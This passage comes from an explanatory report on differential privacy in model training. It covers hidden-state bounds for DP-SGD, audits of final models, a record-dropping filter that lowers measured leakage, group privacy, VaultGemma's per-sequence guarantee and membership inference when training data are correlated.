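2. They compute the logarithm of the likelihood ratio Λₜ for v.
3. They add the result to the total and erase v, which makes room for the next noisy value.

Suppose the parameter is 571.3, which represents total evidence of 0.57 and a latest value of 1.3. With q = 0.1 and σ = 1, a value of 1.3 adds evidence of 0.12, bringing the total to 0.69. The next parameter is therefore 690 plus a new noisy value. At the end of training, the total is the log-likelihood ratio for the entire run, apart from rounding. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, an attacker who watched every step couldn't do better than one who reads this total from the final parameter.

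Clipping doesn't prevent this, because the records in a batch together supply the required change, each contributing a tiny part. Annamalai trained on ten billion zeros, 5,000 times with a single 1 and 5,000 times without it. The empirical ε from the final parameter matched the theoretical ε from composition for theoretical values from 1 to 10.

Nobody would train a useful model with this loss, but DP-SGD's guarantee has to hold for every loss and every dataset, so the counterexample shows that hiding the intermediate models does not justify a smaller ε in general. Annamalai leaves open whether the losses used in practice have a property that would allow a smaller ε.

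### Gradients planted in real networks

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, came closer to ordinary training by auditing image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They picked one of the network's parameters before training and, at chosen steps, added a gradient of length C whose only nonzero entry was for that parameter. Their attacker knew the starting parameters and the batches, and measured how far the chosen parameter had moved by the end of training. Earlier audits of final models had usually planted a mislabelled record instead and measured the model's loss on it.

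When they planted the gradient at all 250 steps, the empirical ε matched the bound from composition, so hiding the intermediate models gave no extra protection. The network behaved like the one-parameter model because it had far more parameters than a batch has records, so the ordinary gradients barely moved any one parameter and the planted shifts added up undisturbed. In a network with only 68 parameters, trained on housing data, the ordinary gradients interfered with the planted shifts. The attack came close to the bound only after the attacker simulated the training to find the parameter that moved least.

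A real record may never produce such a steady gradient, but Cebere and colleagues cite a method for sabotaging a network's design and starting parameters so that a chosen record comes very close.

They next planted the gradient at every fifth or every twenty-fifth step, and trained for longer to keep the number of planted gradients at 250. The empirical ε was now below the bound, and the gap was larger with the longer interval. The one-parameter model predicts this. If the other gradients do not depend on the planted one, hiding the steps divides μ by √5, or about 2.2, for the five-step interval and by 5 for the twenty-five-step interval.

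However, a planted gradient might change the other records' gradients at later steps, which would carry its effect forward. To test the worst case, Cebere and colleagues simulated a one-parameter process in which they controlled all the gradients. They planted a gradient at the first step only. At every later step, the other records' gradients moved the parameter as far as clipping allows, in a direction that depended on which side of a threshold the parameter was on. A small early shift could therefore change the direction of later updates.

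The outcome depended on the size of the batch relative to the noise. A batch of B records can contribute gradients with a total norm of up to BC, against noise with standard deviation σC. When B was large enough relative to σ, the final parameter revealed as much as the first update had, so hiding the intermediate models gave no protection. When B was small relative to σ, the empirical ε fell over the first few steps and then levelled off above zero. With a convex loss, it would have kept falling.

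The drop for small batches is good evidence of extra protection, but not proof, because an audit measures only the attacks that the auditors tried. The hospital, with batches of 100 and σ = 1, appears not to get this protection anyway, since Cebere and colleagues' simulated batches had at most 16 records. Its patients may still be safer than the worst case, since Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that a record in a real network could steer the other records' gradients so effectively.

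### Limits that hold without convexity

Two groups have proved that the privacy loss can stop growing as training continues, even when the training loss is not convex. Both proofs require the model's parameters to stay within a bounded region, and both results are weak at realistic noise levels.

Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, assume only clipping and projection. Let ν = ησC/B be the standard deviation of the noise that one step adds to each parameter, and fix a value of ε. If δₜ is their bound on δ after t steps, then

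δₜ = (1 − q) · ρ · δₜ₋₁ + q · ρ

where ρ is the δ for Gaussian noise with μ = (D + 2ηC)/ν. The first term covers steps that don't use the target record, and the second covers steps that do. Since ρ is below 1, δₜ never exceeds qρ/(1 − (1 − q)ρ), however long training lasts.

This limit is informative only if the noise in a single step is comparable to the size of the whole region. In Asoodeh and Diaz's illustration, the region has a diameter of 3, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 1, and the gradients can move the model by at most 0.02 per step. A model could hardly learn anything under those conditions. With the hospital's settings, ν is 0.001, so even a region of diameter 1 gives μ = 1,200 and a ρ that is practically 1, and the theorem guarantees only that δ is at most 1. The theorem is also compatible with Annamalai's counterexample, because that loss needs a region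 large enough to store its digits, and the limit is uninformative for a region that large.

Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, add a condition on the gradient, called *Hölder continuity*:

|∇ℓ(θ) − ∇ℓ(θ′)| ≤ M · |θ − θ′|^λ, for some λ above 0 and at most 1

When λ = 1, this condition is ordinary smoothness. Smaller values let the gradient change more sharply but not jump, so the condition excludes Annamalai's loss.

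For a smooth loss that isn't convex, a step can multiply the distance between two runs by up to c = 1 + ηM. The noise from each successive step then hides less of an early difference, and the total is worth at most

1/c² + 1/c⁴ + 1/c⁶ + … = 1/(c² − 1)

steps of noise. If ηM = 0.1, that is 4.8 steps, however long training continues. With a convex loss every step counts in full, so 1,000 steps hide a difference as well as 1,000 steps of noise can.

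Chien and Li acknowledge that their result has practical limits. Their bound improves on composition only after a burn-in period, which is longer than for convex losses. The constant M tends to be large for a neural network treated as a whole, and clipping creates kinks that complicate the proof. They estimated M for a small two-layer network but don't claim that networks in general satisfy the condition.

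### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer proofs cover particular kinds of model or change the training algorithm. In *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) analysed linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, trained in one pass and without clipping. They replaced the training steps with a continuous random process whose distribution they could calculate, and used it to approximate the privacy loss from publishing the last model, an intermediate one or an average of several. The approximation relies on a conjecture that the training steps and the continuous process have the same distribution when the model is large. Simulations support the conjecture, but a hospital couldn't base a guarantee on it yet.

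Watkins and Arora draw the noise only once, before training starts. They add it to the loss as a random linear term, run ordinary gradient descent and publish the final model. For models such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, they prove a guarantee that doesn't add up privacy losses over the steps. The intermediate models must stay hidden because the same noise enters every update. Anyone who saw two consecutive updates could subtract one from the other to cancel the noise and recover the exact change in the gradient.

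*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) is the work closest to large language models. Zeroth-order methods save a lot of memory because they don't compute gradients. They compare the training loss at two nearby settings of the parameters and move towards the lower one. Other researchers had already used such methods to privately fine-tune models with more than 60 billion parameters, using composition to analyze privacy. Chien and colleagues gave the first proof for these methods that the privacy loss levels off when the trainer publishes only the final model. To do this, they had to change the algorithm to add some noise in every direction as well as along each step. The proof covers non-convex training losses, but it still assumes smoothness, gradients of limited length and a bounded region, and nobody has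 shown that a large language model meets those conditions with useful constants.

### What a publisher can claim

A hospital that trains an ordinary neural network with DP-SGD should report the ε and δ, or the μ, that composition gives, as if it had published every intermediate model. It can add that it kept those models secret, which probably makes attacks harder, but it can't claim a smaller ε for doing so. In October 2026, Bok still described the improved bounds for final models as requiring restrictive assumptions such as convexity. The figure from composition remains valid even if someone later leaks the intermediate models.

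The hospital could claim a smaller ε by training a simpler model. It might take a network that someone else trained on public images and train only the last layer on its patients' scans. With the usual classification loss, this is a convex problem. Scaling each scan's features to a fixed length limits the gradients and the curvature, and a penalty on large parameters makes the loss strongly convex. If the hospital also added projection and set C high enough that clipping never took effect, it could meet Altschuler and Talwar's conditions. It would need a version of their bound with explicit constants, and the bound would help only if training ran past the burn-in period. The hospital would then have to keep its checkpoints secret permanently, because the smaller ε wouldn't cover them.

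## What have audits of finished models found?

Composition gives the hospital an upper limit on what its training procedure can leak, and an audit gives a lower limit. The auditor attacks the procedure and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success. If the two limits are close, the upper limit can't be lowered much. A wide gap means that either the procedure leaks less than the upper limit allows or the attack was too weak.

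### From error rates to an empirical ε

Annamalai and De Cristofaro audited DP-SGD with an attacker who sees only the final model. Each audit went as follows.

1. They chose a dataset and a canary, which is a record picked because it should be easy to detect. Theirs was usually a blank image.
2. They trained 100 models on the dataset and 100 on the dataset plus the canary, all from the same starting weights.
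3. They computed each final model's loss on the canary and guessed that the canary was present if the loss was below a threshold.
4. They counted the false positives among the models trained without the canary and the false negatives among those trained with it, which gave the FPR and the false negative rate (FNR).
5. They replaced both rates with upper confidence limits, because 100 models give only a rough estimate.
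6. They converted these limits into μ, and μ into ε.

The conversion to μ is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

Suppose the proven ε is 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to μ = 2. The attack flags 10 of the 100 models trained without the canary and misses 20 of the 100 trained with it. These observed rates give μ = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and ε ≈ 10.8, which is above the proven value. With so few models, though, the true rates could be several percentage points higher. With 95% joint confidence, they are at most 17.6% and 29.2%. These limits give μ = 0.93 + 0.55 = 1.48 and an *empirical ε* of 6.9.

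This figure depends on assuming that the trade-off curve is Gaussian. An auditor who doesn't assume this can use only the basic inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which gives

ε ≥ log((0.708 − δ) / 0.176) ≈ 1.4

The same 200 models therefore support an estimate of 6.9 or 1.4, depending on the assumption. Without assuming a Gaussian curve, even an attack that made no mistakes on 200 models would show only that ε is at least 3.3. To show that ε is at least 8, such an attack would need about 11,000 models trained with the canary and 11,000 trained without it.

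An audit can give only a lower bound on ε, because differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every attack, while the auditor tries a few. A low empirical ε therefore shows only that the auditor's attacks failed, and a better canary or attack could raise it. A high empirical ε is evidence of leakage. If it is reliably above the proven ε, the proof or the code is wrong, and audits have exposed coding errors this way.

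When an auditor fails to refute a privacy guarantee, the guarantee may still be false, because the confidence level allows for chance variation between training runs but not for attacks that nobody tried. Annamalai and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write that clients can be assured the guarantee holds at the chosen level of confidence.

### Starting weights that expose the canary

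Earlier audits of final models found much less leakage than the proofs allow. Annamalai and De Cristofaro noticed that these audits trained models from random weights, although DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting weights. They therefore looked for starting weights that would make the canary easier to detect.

They split each dataset in half, trained a model without differential privacy on one half, and used its weights as the starting point for private training on the other. For CIFAR-10, they first trained the starting model on CIFAR-100. The table gives the average empirical ε from five audits of 200 models each. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits.

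| Proven ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, worst-case start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, worst-case start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

The starting parameters matter because a model that already fits ordinary images has small gradients on them, while its gradient on the blank canary image stays large. On MNIST, five passes of preliminary training cut the average length of the clipped gradients at the first private step from 1.00 to 0.51. The other records then move the weights less, so the canary's effect is easier to see in the final model.

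A hospital could unintentionally put itself in a similar position by starting from a model that someone else trained on public scans. That model may already fit most of the hospital's patients well, which would make an unusual patient stand out more. The hospital may also be unable to tell whether the supplier chose the weights to make this worse.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro also tested a 28-layer network that others had trained on a large public image collection. They trained only its last layer privately, on CIFAR-10, and used 1,000 models per audit. At a proven ε of 10, the empirical ε was 9.33 with worst-case initial parameters and 9.19 with ordinary ones, although the paper's introduction gives lower figures of 8.30 and 7.69. Training only the last layer is a convex problem, where in theory hiding the intermediate models eventually helps. It can't have helped much here, because the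 final model already revealed nearly as much as the proof allows.

These figures are uncertain, partly because Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the threshold using the same models on which they tested it, which tends to inflate the result. At a proven ε of 1, one of the five last-layer audits gave an empirical ε of 1.37, which they attribute to random variation. They trained on every record at every step, so the results don't cover training with secret random batches, where Cebere and colleagues found a larger gap in their crafted-gradient audits.

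### A filter that keeps the proven ε

Nearly all audits of private training have examined DP-SGD or close variants. In August 2026, Modi and colleagues asked whether a trainer could change the algorithm so that audits would detect less, without weakening the privacy proof or losing much accuracy.

One method removes unusual records during training. After each pass through the data, the trainer scores every record by the largest entry in its gradient and drops the five highest-scoring records in each class for the rest of training. Over 100 passes, this removes 5,000 images, which is 8.3% of the MNIST training set or 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

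The proven ε stays the same because the filter can't make neighbouring datasets less alike. Imagine two training runs, one with the hospital's target patient and one without, that have produced the same model so far. A score depends only on the record and the current model, so the other 9,999 patients have the same scores in both runs. Suppose for simplicity that the filter drops five patients in total:

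- If the target is not among the five highest scorers, both runs drop the same five patients.
- If the target is among them, one run drops the target and four others. The other run drops those four and the next patient on the list. The remaining datasets still differ by one record.

Composition requires only that the datasets be neighbours at each step, given everything the attacker has seen so far, so the total privacy loss doesn't change. A score that compared each gradient with the average would break the argument, because the target could then change everyone's score. The hospital would also have to keep the list of dropped patients secret.

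With a blank canary on MNIST and a proven ε of 10, the filter reduced the empirical ε from 3.71 to 0. Modi and colleagues then tried other canaries:

| Canary, at a proven ε of 10 | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the model | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
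| Image built along the direction in which the data vary least | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

In 24 of 25 settings, accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The exception was a set of shopping records at a proven ε of 10, where accuracy on new records fell from 87.7% to 83.1%. The filter also helped less there, lowering the empirical ε only from 2.05 to 1.28 when Modi and colleagues chose the threshold on one half of the models and tested it on the other.

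### How much the statistics matter

The figures of 3.71 and 0 rely on two common auditing shortcuts. One is choosing and testing the best threshold on the same models, and the other is assuming a Gaussian trade-off curve. Modi and colleagues prove that the Gaussian assumption can fail when batches are random or the intermediate models are hidden, both of which are usual in DP-SGD.

They chose the shortcuts because both tend to make leakage look larger, and so make their own filter look worse. They also report results without the shortcuts. The table shows the empirical ε for ordinary DP-SGD, with no filter, on MNIST at a proven ε of 10.

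| Method | 400 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts | 3.71 | 4.01 |
| Gaussian curve, threshold chosen on separate models | 1.58 | 2.31 |
| No Gaussian curve, threshold chosen on the same models | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Neither shortcut | 0.18 | 0.89 |

With the filter, every corresponding figure was 0, except for 0.09 with 1,000 models and both shortcuts. The filter looks better than ordinary DP-SGD under every method, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. With 400 models and valid statistics, the figure fell only from 0.18 to 0. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's results need the same caution because they also relied on both shortcuts. Annamalai and colleagues found that audits often report confidence intervals that aren't valid for the method used.

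### Attacks and people that the filter handles badly

The filter failed against attackers who could plant gradients directly. In one test, Modi and colleagues planted 500 identical gradients just small enough to escape removal. The empirical ε for the whole group was 27.26 with or without the filter. This doesn't contradict the proof, which limits only the effect of a single record.

In another test, the filter increased the measured privacy loss. The test used 500 planted gradients in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the larger gradients and left the smaller ones unopposed, which raised the group's empirical ε from 4.43 to 27.26. An outsider who can only contribute records would find this hard to copy. Modi and colleagues tried to produce the same effect with specially designed inputs and failed,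 because they couldn't control the size of the gradients throughout training.

The filter also removes minority groups disproportionately. Modi and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits to give each class a common colour and a rare one. When the rare colour made up 0.5% of a class, the filter removed every image in that colour and about 1% of the others. At 5%, it removed between a fifth and just over a quarter of the rare images. At 25%, it removed 3–4% of the rare images.

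They argue that any method that reduces measurable leakage will tend to do this, because minority records are the ones that models memorise. With the rare colour at 25% and no filter, a canary from the minority had an empirical ε of 1.15, against 0.04 for one from the majority. This could do serious harm in medicine, where a filter of this kind might remove patients whose records are most needed to train a diagnostic model. The most exposed mammograms in Knolle and colleagues' study were disproportionately those with findings suspicious of cancer.

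### Better privacy or blind audits?

Modi and colleagues offer two explanations for the near-zero results. The filtered procedure may have a much smaller ε than its proof shows, at least against someone who sees only the final model, or it may still leak information in ways that existing audits can't detect.

The protection is probably real for conspicuous records, since training drops them before the model has learned much from them. Auditors choose canaries because they are conspicuous, and the filter is designed to remove such records. A patient's record that always scores just below the cut-off, however, stays in training for all 100 passes.

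Modi and colleagues first tested for this kind of leakage by trying to design an image that would escape the filter and still be detectable. The best attempts delayed its removal from about the sixth pass to the seventeenth, and the version they audited was harder to detect than the original even without the filter. They also checked whether removing the most exposed records made others more exposed, as earlier research had found with ordinary training. Across 1,000 MNIST models, no ordinary training image was nearly as exposed as the blank canary had been without the filter.

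These checks support the optimistic reading, but only for small networks and simple images. The result was less favourable in a test for a whole group of 500 mislabelled images planted in CIFAR-10. The filter reduced the group's empirical ε only from 3.54 to 2.67, even though it removed about three-quarters of such images in a similar test. A hospital that used the filter would still have to report the ε from composition.

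### Audits that need only one training run

Training hundreds of models is impractical when a single one is expensive. Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues (2024), in *PANORAMIA*, describe a cheaper method, proposed by Steinke and colleagues in 2023, that tests many canaries on one model instead of one canary on many models. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains the model, then guesses which canaries it trained on, skipping any they are unsure about.

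If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, the auditor can't expect to do better than if each guess were independently right with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 80 are right. A simple allowance for luck, at 95% confidence, lowers the accuracy from 80% to 68%. The empirical ε is then log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75.

One-run audits need less computation but are less sensitive. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the best one-run audits of DP-SGD reached an empirical ε of only about 4.5 when the proven ε was 8, even though the auditor could plant gradients and see every intermediate model. One-run audits can come close to the proven ε for simpler procedures, such as adding noise to a single result, but this can take millions of canaries. Modi and colleagues ran a one-run audit with 500 mislabelled images on CIFAR-10 and measured an empirical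 ε of 0.20 without their filter and 0.10 with it, at a proven ε of 10.

Using many canaries can also change what the auditor is measuring, since they can lower the model's accuracy. Annamalai and De Cristofaro warn that it may be hard to combine one-run audits with their worst-case starting parameters, which work by keeping every other record's gradient small. The auditor also has to decide before training which canaries to include, so the method can't test an existing model unless someone planned for it.

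Kazmi and colleagues' method, PANORAMIA, can be used after training. The auditor needs some records known to be members, and trains a generator to produce artificial records that resemble them. The auditor then runs an attack that uses the model to try to separate the real members from the artificial non-members. This attack could succeed just by recognising artificial data, so the auditor also trains a classifier without access to the model and subtracts its result from the attack's.

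The result is an estimate of leakage, not a lower bound. If the comparison classifier misses some of the differences between real and artificial records, the auditor subtracts too little and counts the rest as leakage.

### Defences without a proof

Many researchers have proposed defences that offer no mathematical guarantee but are meant to stop realistic attacks with less loss of accuracy. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue that the usual tests make these defences look much safer than they are.

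They illustrate the problem with a deliberately absurd defence that publishes a 1 if one particular person is in the training data and a 0 otherwise. This exposes that person completely, but in a test on 20,000 people, the attack's TPR can exceed its FPR by at most 1/20,000, so the defence looks almost perfect. Real models show a milder version of this problem. In the team's CIFAR-10 experiment, the average was 4%, even though the attack almost always found one of the records.

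That experiment took 20,000 models. To get a similar answer with 64, Aerni and colleagues planted 500 canaries that imitate the most exposed records and measured the attack's success on those alone. They tested five defences on CIFAR-10 models with at least 88% accuracy, choosing canaries to suit each defence. The last column gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Canaries | TPR |
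|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains the model to be less confident, then randomises its probabilities | Mislabelled images | About 30% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss from falling too low | Mislabelled images | Above 72% |
| SELENA | Trains on predictions from models that never saw the record | Mislabelled images with a near-duplicate in the data | 53% |
| Data-free distillation | Trains the final model only on artificial images | Mislabelled images | 72% |
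| Self-supervised learning | Learns most of its features without labels | Images from another collection | Up to 65% |

These rates were 2 to more than 50 times the averages over ordinary images. The defences also ranked differently. Data-free distillation had looked like one of the safest on average but was the second most exposed in the new test.

SELENA shows why the canaries have to suit the defence. Its designers had proved that the models it queries about a record reveal nothing about that record. But if the training data contains both a mislabelled record and a near-duplicate of it, the models that SELENA queries about the near-duplicate may have trained on the mislabelled record, and so pass its wrong label on to the final model. The attack's TPR was only 14% for an isolated mislabelled image, but the attack was almost perfect when the near-duplicate was always in the training data.

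Aerni and colleagues then treated DP-SGD as an unproven defence, adding so little noise that ε was above 3,000, which makes the formal guarantee worthless. Even so, DP-SGD leaked a tenth as much as the best of the five defences at about the same accuracy. With an ε above 10⁸, it reached 91% accuracy and still leaked far less than defences of similar accuracy. At around 92% accuracy, however, it no longer gave reasonable protection either.

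HAMP hides a model's confidence by replacing its output probabilities with random ones in the same order. This limited LiRA to a TPR of 2.1% on ordinary images, but an attack that used only the predicted labels found nearly three times as many members. Anyone who has the weights can also skip the randomising step, so masking the outputs gives no protection once a hospital publishes them.

Weight access helped even more directly in self-supervised learning, where an attack on the network's internal features found about three times as many members as LiRA did using the model's final outputs. Training had fitted those features to individual images, and the final outputs carried only part of that signal.

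Modi and colleagues later repeated the label-only attack on HAMP and obtained a TPR of 28.5% at an FPR of 0.1%. The same attack had a TPR of 0.95% against their own filter, used without noise. The lower figure is encouraging, but the canaries were again mislabelled images, which the filter is good at removing. By Aerni and colleagues' standard, a convincing test would use records that target the filter's weaknesses. Modi and colleagues tried once to design such a record but failed.

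### Tools for checking a model before release

A hospital can run these attacks with existing software. SACRO-ML is an open-source Python package from British researchers, intended for secure facilities where approved researchers analyse confidential data. Before a trained model leaves the facility, staff can use it to run membership inference attacks on the model, including LiRA, and attacks that try to infer missing values in a record.

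France's data-protection authority, CNIL, is developing a software library called PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models). Its partners are the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital-platform specialists at PEReN, and the privacy research project IPoP. CNIL's announcement, *PANAME*, says that existing tests often need much more development before companies can use them, and that no common framework exists for writing them. CNIL promises to make all or part of the library open source.

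PANAME is also meant to help organisations judge whether a model itself counts as processing personal data under European law. For that question, a failed test is more informative than a passed one, because a successful attack is evidence that personal data can be recovered, while a pass shows only that the attacks in the library did not succeed.

The project began in June 2025 and is scheduled to run for 18 months, to the end of 2026. In March 2026 the library was ready for outside trials, and CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited organisations to take part. The call describes tests for extracting training data from a model and for re-identifying the people in that data.

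## Whom and what does the guarantee cover?

A proven ε limits how much a model can reveal about one unit of its training data, and the trainer chooses the unit. So far, protecting a record has meant protecting a patient because each patient had exactly one record, which is rarely true of real hospital data.

### Ten scans from one patient

Suppose the hospital counts each scan as a record and trains with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and one patient has ten scans in the data. Let D₁₀ be the full dataset, D₉ the dataset without one of those scans, and so on down to D₀, which has none of them. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e, so

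P[A(D₁₀) ∈ S] ≤ e · P[A(D₉) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e¹⁰ · P[A(D₀) ∈ S]

The patient's guarantee is therefore only ε = 10, which allows their scans to make an outcome about 22,000 times more likely. This rule is called *group privacy*. For k records, it replaces ε with kε and δ with

δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

| Scans from the patient | Patient's ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, with δ = 0 | Patient's δ if each scan has δ = 10⁻⁵ |
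|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27% | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.74% | 0.00004 |
| 5 | 5 | 15% | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 10 | over 99.9% | 0.13 |

With a δ of 0.13, a procedure could publish the patient's whole file in about one training run in eight and still satisfy the guarantee. The mammogram patients in Knolle and colleagues' study had nearly twenty images each, so ten scans per patient is not extreme.

These figures are upper limits, approached only if all the patient's scans push the model in the same direction, though scans of the same body may well do that to some extent.

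The hospital can avoid the problem by making the patient the unit. In DP-SGD, it would draw patients at random instead of scans, add up the gradients from all of a patient's scans, and clip that sum once to length C. The usual calculation then gives an ε for the whole patient. The drawback is that a patient with ten scans can influence each update no more than a patient with one.

### What Google guarantees for VaultGemma

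Text from the web has no such obvious unit. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The 13 trillion tokens of training data would make up about 13 billion sequences, so δ is roughly 1 divided by the number of sequences, which is near the upper limit of normal practice.

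Training with differential privacy substantially lowered VaultGemma's performance. It correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while a Gemma 3 model of the same size, trained without it, answered 40%. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's overall performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

The guarantee applies to each sequence, not to a whole document or person. Google packed short documents together into one sequence and split long ones across several. It also sampled documents from some sources more than once, up to seven times, and the guarantee counts repeated sequences as separate units. If a document fills one sequence and appears seven times, group privacy gives it ε = 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is practically no protection. A person who wrote or appears in hundreds of documents has even less protection.

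Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in a blog post, also titled *VaultGemma*, that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally provide it. They add that protecting each user would be better wherever the data clearly belong to particular users. Their description of the single-sequence case somewhat overstates the protection, since ε = 2 still allows an attacker's belief that a sequence was in the data to rise from 10% to 45%.

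Tests of memorisation are consistent with this account. Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages sampled from the training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorised passages, even when they allowed small differences from the original text.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) instead tests models on 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, including a long code that nobody could guess from its first half. A non-private Gemma 2 model with twice as many parameters completed 10.9%, and a Llama model of about VaultGemma's size completed 10.7%.

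Private training therefore seems to have helped only modestly with these passages, although differences in size and training data make the comparison less clear. Diwan and colleagues couldn't check how often each passage appears in Google's data. Their result is consistent with the guarantee, which is weak for text that occurs many times.

### Was the record there, or what did it contain?

The guarantee also depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Suppose the outsider wants to learn a patient's diagnosis and already knows that the hospital trained on the patient's record. The outsider has to distinguish a model trained on the record with one diagnosis from a model trained on the same record with a different diagnosis.

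Those two datasets differ by a substitution. If the hospital calculated ε for adding or removing a record, its figure limits this attack only through the doubling rule from earlier, which also raises δ:

ε for substitution = 2ε, and δ for substitution = (1 + e^ε) · δ

In DP-SGD, counting substitutions can double μ, and ε at a fixed δ can then more than double. For example, if μ rises from 1 to 2, ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ rises from 4.4 to 10.0, and the highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% rises from 1.8% to 14%.

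In *Beyond Membership* (2025), Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues audited models to see whether this extra leakage occurs in practice. They began with an artificial worst case in which two versions of a record had opposite gradients of length C and all other records had zero gradients. The empirical ε was higher than the ε calculated for adding or removing a record, and close to the ε calculated for substituting one.

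They then trained the last layer of an image classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Each audit used 2,500 models, half trained with a target image and half with a replacement, and the attacker saw only the final model. When each training step used a large share of the data, the empirical ε exceeded the add-or-remove figure for every type of replacement they tried, including a different photograph and the same photograph with a different label.

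The attack was weaker when each training step used less of the data. When Pradhan and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on 50,000 shopping records, the measured leakage exceeded the add-or-remove figure with planted gradients but not with replacement records. These audits assumed a Gaussian trade-off curve, which can make leakage look larger than it is.

The add-or-remove guarantee still holds for whether a record was present, but a hospital could mistakenly quote it as protection for diagnoses. Pradhan and colleagues note that most software for private training calculates the add-or-remove ε, so a hospital that wants to protect the contents of records has to calculate the ε for substitution itself.

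VaultGemma's guarantee compares training on a sequence with training on a blank in its place. Pradhan and colleagues treat this as having the same meaning as adding or removing the sequence. For an attacker trying to tell which of two phone numbers a sequence contained, the general rule gives ε = 4 instead of 2.

### When the members have something in common

As noted earlier, the usual limits on membership attacks assume that the target's presence doesn't change who else is likely to be in the data. Thudi and colleagues build this into their proof by having the trainer include each record independently of the others. To see why it matters, compare the two probabilities that make up the attacker's likelihood ratio:

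P(model | target in) = Σ P(others | target in) · P(model | others and target)

P(model | target out) = Σ P(others | target out) · P(model | others)

Each sum runs over every group of other patients the hospital might have used. For any one group, differential privacy limits how much the last factors in the two lines can differ. The same limit applies to the sums if P(others) is the same in both lines, but otherwise the sums can differ by much more.

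Suppose a publisher picks one of two hospitals by a secret coin flip and releases the average cholesterol of all its 10,000 patients, with noise added. The true average is 5.0 mmol/L at the first hospital and 5.2 at the second. As in the earlier example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives μ = 1, which would normally limit an attack to a TPR of 1.8% at an FPR of 0.1%. But the two averages are 200 standard deviations apart, so an outsider who knows that the target attends the first hospital can be almost certain which hospital the publisher used, and therefore whether the target is in the data.

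Humphries and colleagues define a membership game like this one. The challenger picks one of several sources at random and trains the model on records from it, and the non-members come from the other sources. The attacker knows what each source's records look like but not which source the challenger picked. Without the model they could only guess, so any success beyond chance comes from the model. In the most extreme case, all the records in a source are identical. Switching sources then changes all n records, and differential privacy gives only the group privacy limit, with nε in place of ε. For 10,000 patients and ε = 0.01, nε = 100.

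They also ran ordinary attacks on privately trained networks, without telling the attacker how the records were related. The attacks used either a loss threshold or reference models.

- **Clusters.** They sorted US census records into two clusters with different characteristics and trained on one. The attacks came close to a perfect membership advantage of 1 at ε = 1 and above. The usual limit at ε = 1 is 0.46.
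- **Gender.** They trained networks to predict income from census records and removed the gender field. An attack on a network trained only on women at ε = 0.01 worked about as well as an attack on a non-private network trained on equal numbers of women and men.
- **Hospitals.** They trained on heart patients from one of four institutions, in Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach, and used the others' patients as non-members. The attack did much better than when they shuffled the patients together first.
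- **Regions.** With 10,000 hospital stays from one Texas health region as members and stays from other regions as non-members, the increase was smaller.

A hospital might miss this risk when it tests its own model. In the gender experiment, the networks were about as accurate on new records with the same gender balance as on their training records, so they seemed to generalise well.

### Is that a failure of differential privacy?

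The usual reply is that these attacks infer something about a group, which differential privacy is not designed to prevent. In the cholesterol example, replacing the target's value with any other would have moved the average by at most 0.001. The outsider would still have identified the hospital and reached the same conclusion about the target. That conclusion came from the other 9,999 patients, so the target could not have prevented it by refusing to take part.

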